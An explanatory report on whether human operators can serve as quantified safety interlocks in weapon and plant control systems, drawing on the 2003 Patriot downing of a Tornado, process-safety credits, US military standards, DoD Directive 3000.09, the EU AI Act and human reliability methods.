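# Human operators as safety interlocks in supervised weapon and control systems

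## What it means to use a person as a safety interlock

A safety interlock is a device or step that prevents a hazardous action unless a set condition holds. The door switch on a microwave oven, for example, keeps the oven from running while the door is open. In many weapon and industrial control systems, a person does this job. A computer tracks an aircraft or a pressure reading and works out a response, which a human operator approves, stops or corrects. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people perform when working with equipment, try to estimate how often such an operator will fail. Engineers already have failure figures for valves, sensors and fuzes, and a figure for the operator would let them include the whole system in one calculation.

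The crew of a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait had this role in the early hours of 23 March 2003, near the start of the Iraq war. The battery fires guided missiles at incoming aircraft and missiles. A symbol on the crew's radar display marked a track heading straight at them as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and they fired. The track was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, and both people aboard died. This account comes from the published summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

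*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports that American investigators found the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* recalls a similar error in December 2024, when a US Navy ship mistook an American Super Hornet for a Houthi missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. Both pilots ejected safely.

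### What counts as a barrier

The Patriot crew was in a position to stop a wrong label from leading to a launch. Safety engineers call this kind of safeguard a barrier, meaning a person or technical system that can stop a chain of events before it causes harm. Engineers in refineries and chemical plants use "protection layer" to mean much the same thing. An interlock is a barrier that works by withholding permission for an action.

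*The CIEHF White Paper on Human Factors in Barrier Management* (McLeod and Randle, 2017) sets out the position of Britain's professional institute for ergonomics, which reserves the word "barrier" for a control that could prevent the harm on its own. Many useful measures do not meet this standard. In a crane lift, the driver's competence and good communications are only supports: they make the lifting plan more likely to work, but nobody should rely on them as the main protection. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) gives similar conditions for chemical plants. Together, the two papers require a barrier to be independent of the fault, able to act in time, specific to the hazard and testable.

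Independence means that whatever caused the hazard must not also disable the barrier. Bridges and colleagues do not count an operator as protection against their own mistake, because the fatigue or faulty instruction that caused it may still be present when the alarm sounds. In Kuwait, the computer made the original mistake when it misclassified the Tornado, but the crew's check was not independent of that classification. The Patriot software treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and the crew also got no IFF reply when they checked. A single fault in the Tornado's IFF equipment affected both the classification and the check. The crew also lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have contradicted the classification, because the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

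A barrier must also suit the hazard, so a fully trained crew can still be a poor barrier against an error that their training hardly covered. Here the hazard was a friendly aircraft labelled as hostile. The inquiry found that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The training had also taught them to engage early and to trust the system.

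Testing of human barriers lags well behind testing of hardware. In *Understanding and managing the non-technical elements of the major accident barrier model*, Bunn, Dunford and Marshall (2025) describe what they have seen as inspectors of North Sea oil and gas installations for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Technical barriers there usually come with a measurable performance standard, such as an activation time or a flow rate. Most companies had no such standard for the tasks that people carry out, and no guidance on how to write one. A usable standard would state who detects the problem, who decides, who acts, how quickly, and what counts as success. Without one, an auditor can check little more than whether the operator has a training certificate.

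### Consent, veto and the two ways to be wrong

Operators of automated systems hold one of two kinds of authority. In a consent role, which military writers often call "in the loop", the machine acts only if the operator approves. In a veto role, or "on the loop", the machine acts unless the operator stops it. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report, reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto. A Patriot crew can move from a consent role to a veto role during a battle by switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode. In both Gulf wars, Patriot batteries engaged ballistic missiles automatically while operators monitored.

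The consent and veto roles are one level apart on the scale, but they differ in how the operator can fail dangerously, that is, fail to stop the harm. In the consent role, the operator must wrongly approve an action, whereas in the veto role, doing nothing is enough. If the operator faints, the system launches nothing under consent and everything under veto. Distraction, a dead headset or slow reading has the same effect. The crew who shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves, so they failed in the way an operator in a consent role does.

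A plant operator who answers alarms has something closer to a veto role, because the pressure keeps rising until somebody intervenes. This limits the use of chemical industry figures in other settings, since they mostly measure how often people fail to respond in time and do not directly measure how often people approve something they should refuse.

The opposite error is the spurious stop, in which the barrier blocks an action that should have gone ahead. In a chemical plant this usually costs only money, because the plant is safe when shut down. Bridges and colleagues count the operator's ability to recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown as an advantage. Air defence has no equivalent safe state, because holding fire against a real missile can also kill people. The battery in Kuwait was there mainly to protect ground troops from missile attack, and if the track had been what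 the symbol indicated, the crew's own lives would have been at risk too.

An air-defence operator can wrongly approve an engagement or wrongly refuse one, so a single failure rate is of very little use. An operator could avoid ever shooting down a friendly aircraft by refusing every engagement, which would make the operator useless, or avoid ever letting a missile through by hesitating by approving every engagement, which would remove the check. Stricter orders about when to fire generally reduce wrongful approvals and increase wrongful refusals, so a low rate of wrongful approvals should be reported with the rate of wrongful refusals.

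Hawley and colleagues describe air defence as a form of process control, in which a person reads displays and responds through controls. The comparison is fair for the operator's mental work, which is why evidence from control rooms is relevant to weapons, but it doesn't hold for the consequences of a spurious stop.

### Fitting the task into the time available

The operator has to detect that something is wrong, diagnose what it is, decide what to do, and do it. Bridges (2010), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, a paper on how chemical plants should count people when they estimate accident risk, sets the total against the time left before harm becomes unavoidable:

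detection + diagnosis + decision + action < time available

Some companies want the total time to be less than half the time available, to leave a margin. Bridges reports this rule but considers the choice of one half arbitrary and knows of no statistics that support it.

An operator's response can take too long even if nobody makes a mistake. If workers discover a fault only on rounds made every four hours, detection alone may take four hours. For diagnosis and decision together, Bridges and colleagues allow a fixed five minutes where the alarm is unambiguous and the unit simple, and ten where the unit is complex. Both allowances assume that the operator has a troubleshooting guide to hand. If the fault is of a new kind, they give the operator no credit in this sort of analysis. Suppose a complex unit has fifteen minutes between the alarm limit and the point of no return. If the operator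 needs one minute to notice the alarm, ten to diagnose and decide, and five to walk out and close a valve, the response takes sixteen minutes, so even a good operator does not qualify as a barrier.

*Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* (Rajeshkumar M., 2026) gives ten seconds as an example of a time too short for manual action, in which the plant needs an automatic trip. It puts the usual requirement for a plant operator at ten to fifteen minutes. The Patriot crew's one minute is much closer to the ten seconds.

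If the operator hasn't decided by the deadline, a system that gives the operator only a veto will act, while one that requires the operator's consent will not. A slower Patriot crew would have been a better safeguard for the Tornado, because the inquiry concluded that with a delay the system would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's flight path changed. If the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay could have led to the Patriot crew's deaths.

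### How engineers state the reliability of hardware

The usual measure of a technical barrier is its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when it has to work. HSE uses this measure for systems that have to perform their safety function no more than once a year, and a failure rate per hour for those that have to act more often. The risk reduction factor is one divided by the PFD. A barrier with a PFD of 0.1 fails on one demand in ten, so it cuts the risk tenfold.

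IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, divides the range into four safety integrity levels (SILs). *SIL Calculations* (2024), a training workshop from an industry group called The 61508 Association, gives the bands as follows.

| Level | PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
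| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |

A barrier that reduces risk by a factor of ten or less falls below the bottom row of the table. The regulator, HSE, still expects instruments in this range to be tested periodically and, where practicable, to be independent of the ordinary controls, according to its guidance to inspectors, *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*. Plant engineers normally credit an operator's response to an alarm with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, which puts the operator just below the bottom row.

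The PFD of a simple device comes from two quantities. One is λ, the rate at which hidden dangerous failures occur: a shutdown valve seizes, say, and nobody can tell because it has not had to close. The other is T, the interval between proof tests, the periodic tests meant to reveal such failures. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the formula. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the chance that the device has already failed is close to zero just after a test and climbs almost in a straight line to about λT just before the next. The average over the interval is half of that:

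PFD ≈ λT/2

If λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and the valve is tested once a year (T = 8,760 hours), λT is 0.00876 and the PFD is about 0.0044. The risk reduction factor is about 228, which is in the SIL 2 band. Testing matters as much as the quality of the valve. If the same valve is tested only once every ten years, its PFD rises to about 0.04, which is in the SIL 1 band.

The formula assumes that each test finds every hidden failure and that the device then returns to service as good as new, but real tests fall short of this. In the 61508 Association's worked example of a pressure-protection system with transmitters, logic and valves, the risk reduction factor drops from 717 to 295 when the calculation assumes that tests reveal 85 to 98 per cent of hidden failures, depending on the part.

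### Why a person's figure is harder to establish

The human counterpart is the human error probability (HEP), which is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error, for one task under stated conditions. Bridges calculates several from one site's records. Operators there used a 46-step start-up procedure four times and made two errors, so the HEP is 2 ÷ (46 × 4), or about 0.011 per step. Per start-up, it is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. Both figures are right, so an HEP is not much use without its unit. On another unit, operators went through a 56-step procedure four times with no errors, and the table gives an HEP of zero. But even if the true rate were 0.013 per step, which is higher than the first unit's, operators would complete all 224 steps without error about one time in twenty.

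Hardware engineers also see few failures of any single component, so they pool data from identical ones. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a component with a failure rate λ of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour that is tested once a year. On average, about 56 years pass before a test finds it failed. An installation with 25 such components can expect to find a failure about every second year, so data for estimating λ gradually accumulates. Operators can't be pooled in the same way because they differ from one another, and each operator's performance also varies from day to day. Bridges estimates that fatigue can multiply errors by up to 20, and that serious neglect of any one of the main working conditions multiplies them by between 3 and 50.

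People also adapt. Unlike a valve, which a test leaves much as it was, an operator gets better at whatever a drill contains. Outside drills, people find short cuts. McLeod and Randle complain that companies plan around "work-as-imagined", the office's tidy version of the job, and overlook the compromises workers actually make. An operator who has seen a machine be right for months may also check it less, an effect that psychologists study as complacency and automation bias. This is a particular problem for the consent role, because a demand on that operator arises only when the machine's recommendation is wrong, and hundreds of sound recommendations may come between demands.

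Operators are seldom tested in a real event, and this gap is the hardest to close. At two chemical plants that Bridges describes, a supervisor handed an operator a card with an alarm condition printed on it and timed the response. The exercise measured whether operators knew what to do and could do it fast enough. As Bridges points out, it could not measure whether they would have noticed the alarm, because they learned of it from the card. In hardware terms, this is a proof test with partial coverage, except that for a valve an engineer can estimate the untested part from failure records. Staff at the plants suggested adding some stress and surprise to the exercise.

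There is also no good human equivalent of the proof-test interval, T. A seized valve stays failed until a test or a demand reveals it, so more frequent tests shorten the time it goes undetected. Most operator errors occur only at the moment of demand, so an earlier inspection could not have found them. Drills may lower the human error probability (HEP), but λT/2 does not describe how.

A human error probability (HEP) can still replace the probability of failure on demand (PFD) in the calculation if it covers the whole task, from detection to action, under the conditions of a real demand. Engineers still need to settle which value they may assign to an operator, and on what evidence. The HEP must measure wrong approvals if the operator's role is to consent, or failures to intervene if the role is to veto. Where a spurious stop can kill, engineers also need a separate figure for the probability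 of one.

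## What safety standards and weapon rules credit an operator with

Chemical plants and refineries have the most settled practice for estimating how much an operator reduces risk. Their engineers use layer of protection analysis, a short calculation for one accident scenario at a time. They estimate how often the scenario will start, multiply that frequency by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each independent safeguard, and compare the result with the frequency of harm the company will tolerate. If the result is too high, they add or improve a safeguard.

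Rajeshkumar M. gives the example of a tank whose inlet valve an operator closes by mistake about once in ten years. The level in the tank falls and an alarm sounds. If nobody responds, the pump that empties the tank can damage its seal and leak, which the company will tolerate once in a thousand years. An automatic trip backs up the alarm, and the analysis shows how reliable the trip has to be:

required PFD of trip = tolerable frequency ÷ (frequency of mistake × PFD of alarm response)

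= 0.001 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.1

Without credit for the alarm response, the required PFD would be 0.01, and the company would have to buy and maintain a trip ten times as reliable, so companies have a financial reason to claim the credit. They could not claim it on a unit with a single operator, because the person who closed the valve cannot also count as the safeguard.

### The tenfold credit for answering an alarm

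The 0.1 for the alarm response is normally the best figure a company may claim for an operator. Rajeshkumar allows a better one only if a human reliability analysis, which calculates an error probability for the particular task, supports it. The conditions for claiming even 0.1 include a clear alarm, a written response and training, as well as independence and enough time.

Bridges and colleagues turn the conditions into a screening test. A company may use 0.1 without further calculation only if all four of these statements are false:

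- The operator has less than 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act.
- The response has no explicit criteria or instructions.
- The response involves several people.
- The operator gets no feedback that the action is working.

If any of these statements is true, the company has to calculate a figure for the task or produce one from its own records. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute and worked as a team, so at least two of the statements were true. By chemical plant standards, nobody could have assumed that the crew would stop nine out of ten wrong engagements.

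The training condition covers every operator on every shift and anyone who might stand in during illness or holidays. The site must keep drill data showing that operators complete the response in time, or validate the figure in some other way. An audit typically follows after one year and then every five years.

The time limits seem to be based more on convention than on measurement. Besides the 15 minutes in the screening test, Bridges and colleagues look for a response window of more than ten minutes if the operator has to troubleshoot out in the plant, and more than five if the operator can do it from the control room. Rajeshkumar suggests that a response time of two minutes, far below the usual ten to fifteen, could qualify if tests showed that operators could manage it consistently.

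The 0.1 has a similar origin. Bridges and colleagues rank four ways of validating a failure figure, from weakest to strongest: expert judgement, generic data, predicted values and site records. A company that passes the screening test relies on expert judgement alone. The tenfold credit is therefore an agreed ceiling, and a particular operator may do much better or much worse. A site could check the 0.1 figure in practice, though. If operators succeed in 29 realistic drills in a row, the site can be 95 per cent confident that their failure rate is below 0.1. Showing a rate below 0.01 with the same confidence would take 299 drills without a failure.

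### The British regulator's two classes of alarm

*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, published by the British regulator HSE, divides the alarms that protect against major accidents into two classes. If an alarm and the operator's response reduce risk by a factor of up to 10, HSE calls the combination a "low integrity safety instrumented alarm function". It expects the company to manage such an alarm more carefully than an ordinary one, with extra documentation, training, maintenance and testing. HSE has separate requirements for alarms when the company claims more than the tenfold credit.

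Above a factor of 10, the combination becomes a "safety instrumented alarm function", and the company has to treat it as a safety instrumented system under IEC 61511. IEC 61511 is the process industry's version of IEC 61508, the general standard behind the safety integrity levels. It allows an operator to be part of such a system, but the system then includes everything from the sensor and alarm to the operator and the valve the operator closes. Rajeshkumar quotes the standard's guidance that "everything needed to perform this action" belongs to the safety function. He takes this to include the pushbutton, its wiring, the control logic, and the operator's procedure and training, all of which the company must validate. The company's specification should also record which indication prompts the action, how long the operator has, and how likely the operator is to succeed.

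IEC 61511 also limits the credit for a plant's ordinary control system to a factor of 10, unless the company builds that system to the standard's own requirements. An alarm that sounds through the ordinary control system therefore cannot enter the higher class, however good the operator is. The tenfold limit on alarm responses is partly due to the alarm equipment.

A company that wants the higher class still needs a reliability figure for the operator. HSE's guidance does not give one, because human reliability assessment "requires expert application and is subject to user error". An inspector can therefore check the sensor and the valve against published requirements, but has to take the operator's figure from the company or its consultant and judge whether the method behind it was sound. The guidance also excludes operators whose own mistakes would start the accident, and more specific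 guidance takes precedence for fuel tanks like those that burned at Buncefield in 2005.

### Where US military safety rules place the operator

The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, applies to everything from vehicles to missile systems. Revision E, which the department issued in 2012 and amended in 2023, sets an order of precedence for dealing with a hazard:

1. Choose a design that eliminates the hazard.
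2. Alter the design to reduce the risk.
3. Add engineered safety features or devices.
4. Provide warning devices.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

An operator who answers an alarm depends on a warning device and training, the two lowest ranks in the standard's order of preference. For hazards that could kill or severely injure, the standard advises against using the last rank alone. A program may still rely on a trained person, but it should first look for a better safeguard.

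Engineers usually rate a risk by its severity and probability, but MIL-STD-882E acknowledges that they can seldom establish the probability that a particular software function will fail, and cannot estimate it from historical data. The standard therefore sorts software into categories by how much control it has and whether anything independent can intervene in time. The category and the severity of the possible accident together determine a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most checking. The table shows the index for accidents that could kill.

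| Software control category | What the software does | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no possibility of intervention in time | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that something or someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 |
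| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no part in controlling hazards | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2, they can skip the code analysis. Giving an operator the time and means to stop a lethal system can move its software from category 1 to category 2, but the software stays at index 1, so engineers must do the same work. They can do less only in category 3, where several independent safeguards cover each hazard. The Patriot crew's check would have been hard to count as one of these safeguards because it relied on the same IFF reply as the software.

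These categories depend on whether an operator can intervene, not on how often the operator would do so correctly. Software can fall in the same category whether its operator misses half of all errors or one in a thousand. The method is still a useful precedent for handling a component whose failure rate cannot be established. The US military restricts what such a component may do and requires more checking as the component's authority grows.

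### Numerical limits for fuzes and nuclear weapons

Weapon hardware has numerical limits on how often it may fail. A fuze, the device that sets off a munition's explosive, must keep the munition safe until after launch. MIL-STD-1316, the US safety standard for fuzes, limits the probability that the fuze's safety system fails before the intended arming sequence begins to one in a million. From then until the munition is a safe distance away, the probability that the fuze arms too early may be no more than one in a thousand.

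No manufacturer could demonstrate a failure rate of one in a million by testing alone, since it would take about three million trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident. Designers therefore rely on independent safety features. The standard requires at least two, and each must respond to a different physical condition. In an artillery shell, for example, one may release under the acceleration of firing and the other under the shell's spin. If each fails one time in a thousand, and nothing makes them fail together, both will fail one time in a million.

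The limits for nuclear weapons date from 1968 and are usually named after Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the US military with the Atomic Energy Commission. In normal storage and handling, the probability that a weapon detonates without the proper signals must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime. In an accident such as a fire or an aircraft crash, it must not exceed one in a million per accident. The accident figure is the closer equivalent of a PFD, because it is the chance that the safeguards fail when they are needed. It is 100,000 times smaller than the 0.1 normally assigned to a plant operator.

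Multiplying the failure probabilities of several safeguards understates the risk if one event can disable more than one of them. Elise Rowan makes this point in a chapter of *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, 2015) that describes a 1961 accident in which a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of the bombs had four safety switches. The break-up disabled two of them and the crash broke a third, so only one switch prevented a detonation.

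Rowan also doubts that US assessments of nuclear weapon risk give enough weight to human error and judgement, though outsiders cannot easily tell because most of the details are secret. She distinguishes accidental detonation from a miscalculated launch, in which people may follow every procedure correctly in response to a false warning. Walske's limits apply only to accidental detonation. In a miscalculated launch, the weapon receives all the proper signals and works as designed, so a weapon can meet the one-in-a-billion limit however likely a mistaken launch order is.

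### The device that checks for human intent

Modern US nuclear weapons contain a switch that gives a person a precisely defined role in the hardware's safety case. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the weapons' non-nuclear parts, call it the intent strong link. This very sturdy switch keeps electrical energy away from the firing system until it receives a particular pattern of 24 pulses of two kinds, known as the unique signal. A single wrong pulse locks the switch.

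The designers chose the pattern so that lightning, crushed wiring or stray current would be extremely unlikely to produce it. The signal comes from outside the weapon and starts with a deliberate human act, such as a crew member operating a control. A second strong link responds to flight conditions, so a weapon that receives the correct signal on the ground should remain safe.

This builds a consent role into the hardware, because the weapon cannot detonate as designed unless somebody has acted. Engineers can estimate how likely a fire or an electrical fault is to imitate the signal, so the device can help meet a limit of one in a million. That estimate does not cover whether the decision to send the signal was sound. If a crew member sends it because of a false warning, the switch will still allow detonation, as it was designed to. Other measures have to protect against a wrong decision,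 including the rule that two people must take part in sensitive steps.

Most supervised weapons depend on their operator for more than proof of intent. A Patriot operator's approval does prove that a human intended the launch, and it did so reliably in Kuwait. But the crew misidentified the aircraft, an error that no device for confirming intent could have detected.

### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

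The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires human judgement but does not state how reliable it must be. The directive was issued in November 2012, according to a primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026), and defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

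The directive's guidelines are meant "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, according to the text that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted when the policy first appeared. The directive's list of possible causes of failure begins with human error, but it sets no maximum probability of failure for the operator or for the weapon as a whole.

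Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and these reviews could show what "appropriate" means in practice. But no weapon had been required to go through one up to March 2019, according to a Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). After the department updated the directive in January 2023, an official told the outlet that the process had started but that the details were classified. The directive also exempts certain systems that operators supervise, including those that defend bases and crewed vehicles against very fast or large-scale attacks. A Patriot battery in automatic mode fits that description. The exemption makes military sense because these attacks leave little time for a human decision, but it removes the review from cases where an operator's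 veto is least likely to work.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the memorandum also requires yearly reviews, which puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the president's wider instruction was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

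The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing the requirement for human judgement into law. Its draft of the fiscal year 2027 defence bill repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds specific requirements. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or stop them, provide a fail-safe route to manual control, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

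A tester could check whether a weapon has each of these features, such as a stop button. The features don't establish how often an operator would press the button when needed, or how much time the operator must have. By comparison, a chemical plant with an alarm and a shutdown button would still have to show that its operators could diagnose the fault and respond in time before it could claim even a tenfold credit.

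Another part of the draft would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could eventually help to supply an HEP, but the repository would also have to record how many engagements operators had reviewed without incident. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to confirm that the weapons work in realistic conditions, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

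The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, the provision would, if it survived, effectively override any attempt to remove the human role through a revised directive. The provision was not yet secure on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged legislators to put robust safeguards into the bill.

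### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach for civilian systems. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including some used in policing, employment and critical infrastructure, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a requirement that makes the article unusually explicit about how a human check can fail.

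For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the article generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This minimum number of people is the closest the article comes to quantifying oversight, and it gives no success rate. The next article requires the provider to declare the AI system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A buyer can therefore learn how often the system is wrong, but the provider need not estimate how many of those errors the overseer will catch.

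Article 14 does not directly apply to weapons, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for civilian high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

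### Should the rules include a number?

The best reason to leave out a number is that human judgement is a legal duty as well as a safeguard. The directive requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to do so "with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war" (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). That law requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military, and to hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. An officer cannot fulfil these duties by being right nine times out of ten. If a regulation accepted a PFD of 0.1, some commanders might treat one error in ten as permitted, and a court might find it harder to hold anyone responsible for that error.

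Some of these judgements also have no agreed correct answer. Investigators can establish whether an aircraft was friendly, but they may never agree on whether the expected civilian harm was excessive, so an error rate for that second decision would mostly measure disagreement between the operator and the examiner. Even where a correct answer exists, a single figure could not apply to both a crew with a minute to decide and a planning staff with a day. The word "appropriate" at least allows the requirement to vary with the weapon and the situation.

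Without any figure, however, a developer can satisfy the wording with a screen, a stop button, a training certificate and an operator who approves everything. The developer might also accept a less reliable identification system because a person will check it, without having to show how many of its errors that person catches. Chemical plants guard against this by crediting an operator with no more than a tenfold reduction in risk, and with none when time is short.

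The legal argument is much weaker against using a number as a design assumption than against using one as a standard of conduct. A road engineer who estimates how many drivers will miss a stop sign does not give anyone permission to miss it. Similarly, a weapon's developers could measure how often trained crews approve engagements of friendly aircraft in tests, publish that rate alongside the rate of wrongful refusals, and set the requirements for the identification system accordingly. Each operator would still have a duty to get every decision right. The calculation would exclude decisions about excessive civilian harm, but the mistake in Kuwait was about whether a track was a missile or a friendly aircraft, and a crew's errors on that question can be counted.

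## How an operator's probability of error is calculated

Engineers calculate a human error probability (HEP) using a family of methods called human reliability analysis (HRA). In *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US nuclear regulator, Kelly and Boring (2009) trace these methods to the 1950s, when Sandia National Laboratories studied human error in aircraft weapon systems. Nuclear power engineers adopted the methods in the 1970s, and most published HEPs now describe work in reactor control rooms.

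The methods share the same basic steps. Consider an invented air-defence operator in a consent role, whose computer has labelled a friendly aircraft "hostile". The analyst's work would go roughly like this:

1. Define the demand. The computer recommends firing at a friendly aircraft, the operator has about a minute, and failure means approving the engagement.
2. Analyse the task. The operator reads the label, compares it with the aircraft's speed, height, route and IFF reply, decides, and refuses.
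3. List the possible errors. The operator might skip a check, look at the wrong track, or take a missing IFF reply as proof.
4. Assign each error a base probability, usually from a published table.
5. Adjust for performance shaping factors, which are conditions such as time, stress and training.
6. Allow for recovery, the chance that the operator or a colleague notices the error before the missile leaves.

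*Hazard Analysis of Interactive Systems* (Hussey and Atchison, 2000), a study funded by Australia's Department of Defence, adds a step before the calculation. Designers should first try to prevent each error or make it easier to correct, and then estimate the risk that remains.

### THERP: looking up small tasks in tables

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann of Sandia National Labs developed the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and published the final version in 1983 as the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. An analyst breaks a job into acts small enough to look up in the handbook's tables. Someone following a short written procedure gets a given step wrong about one time in 1,000. Someone operating a valve with an unclear label picks the wrong one about one time in 100. If a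 control moves the opposite way from what most people expect, the operator makes an error one time in 20.

The analyst then draws an event tree, a diagram that branches into success and failure at each step, and multiplies the probabilities along each path. Further branches show whether someone catches and corrects an error. Suppose a technician omits a step with a probability of 0.001, and a colleague who checks the work misses one such omission in ten. The omission goes uncorrected with a probability of 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, provided that the two failures are independent.

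THERP has a curve showing the probability that a control room crew has not correctly diagnosed an abnormal event by a given time after the first alarm.

| Time since the alarm | Probability of failed diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.0 |
| 10 minutes | 0.5 |
| 20 minutes | 0.1 |
| 30 minutes | 0.01 |
| 1 hour | 0.001 |
| 1 day | 0.0001 |

These are cautious values for a first screening. The handbook has a second curve for detailed work, with probabilities ten times lower from 20 minutes onwards, but it also starts at 1.0 for the first minute. Applying either curve to the Patriot crew in Kuwait would be a misuse, because air-defence crews train to decide in seconds and reactor crews do not. The result would be that the crew were certain to fail. The curves also combine crews who are still undecided with crews who have settled on the wrong answer, although an undecided operator in a consent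 role has not yet fired at anyone.

The handbook's figures are based only partly on measurements. *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1978) calls them "derived" data and describes the work as an expansion of the error analysis in the NRC's 1975 study of reactor accidents. Records of errors in nuclear plants were scarce, so Swain and Guttmann adapted figures from other industries, weapons work and experiments, and used their judgement where they had no figures to adapt. The diagnosis curve came largely from estimates that specialists agreed on.

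### Taking nuclear weapons apart

Analysts from Los Alamos National Laboratory applied THERP to the work of technicians who dismantle nuclear weapons at the Pantex plant in Texas. The weapons contain high explosive and toxic material, so dropping or striking one could start an accident that scatters the toxic material. The details are classified, and *A Human Reliability Analysis of a Nuclear Explosives Dismantlement* (Bott, 1995) mainly describes the method.

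The analysts watched the work many times, studied videotapes of it and interviewed technicians. They also tried some of the critical operations themselves to find out whether the errors they had imagined were physically possible. Some errors could start an accident at once, while others only made one possible later. For example, technicians use a fixture with screw-in wedges to separate two tightly joined components. If they do not back the wedges out far enough, a component can stay caught in the fixture and fall during a later lift.

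How the analysts estimated a probability depended on the kind of behaviour. For rule-based work, in which a technician follows a procedure, they used THERP. For skill-based work, such as carrying parts by hand, they preferred the plant's own records:

HEP per lift = drops per dismantlement ÷ hand lifts per dismantlement

According to the records, technicians dropped high explosive very rarely and nuclear components considerably more often. Bott attributes this to technicians seeing a dropped explosive as a threat to their lives and a dropped nuclear component as an administrative nightmare. The analysts inferred from this that technicians would take even less care with tools, so they set the probability of dropping one at three times that of dropping a nuclear component. The records themselves were incomplete, because Pantex had accidentally destroyed some older incident reports, leaving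 only their titles.

The third kind of behaviour, knowledge-based, is working out what to do when no rule covers the situation. The analysts gave no error probabilities for it. They recommended written procedures for every foreseeable emergency, so that technicians would seldom need to improvise, and suggested rehearsing the rest. An air-defence operator who has to doubt a label because several small things look odd is doing something close to knowledge-based work.

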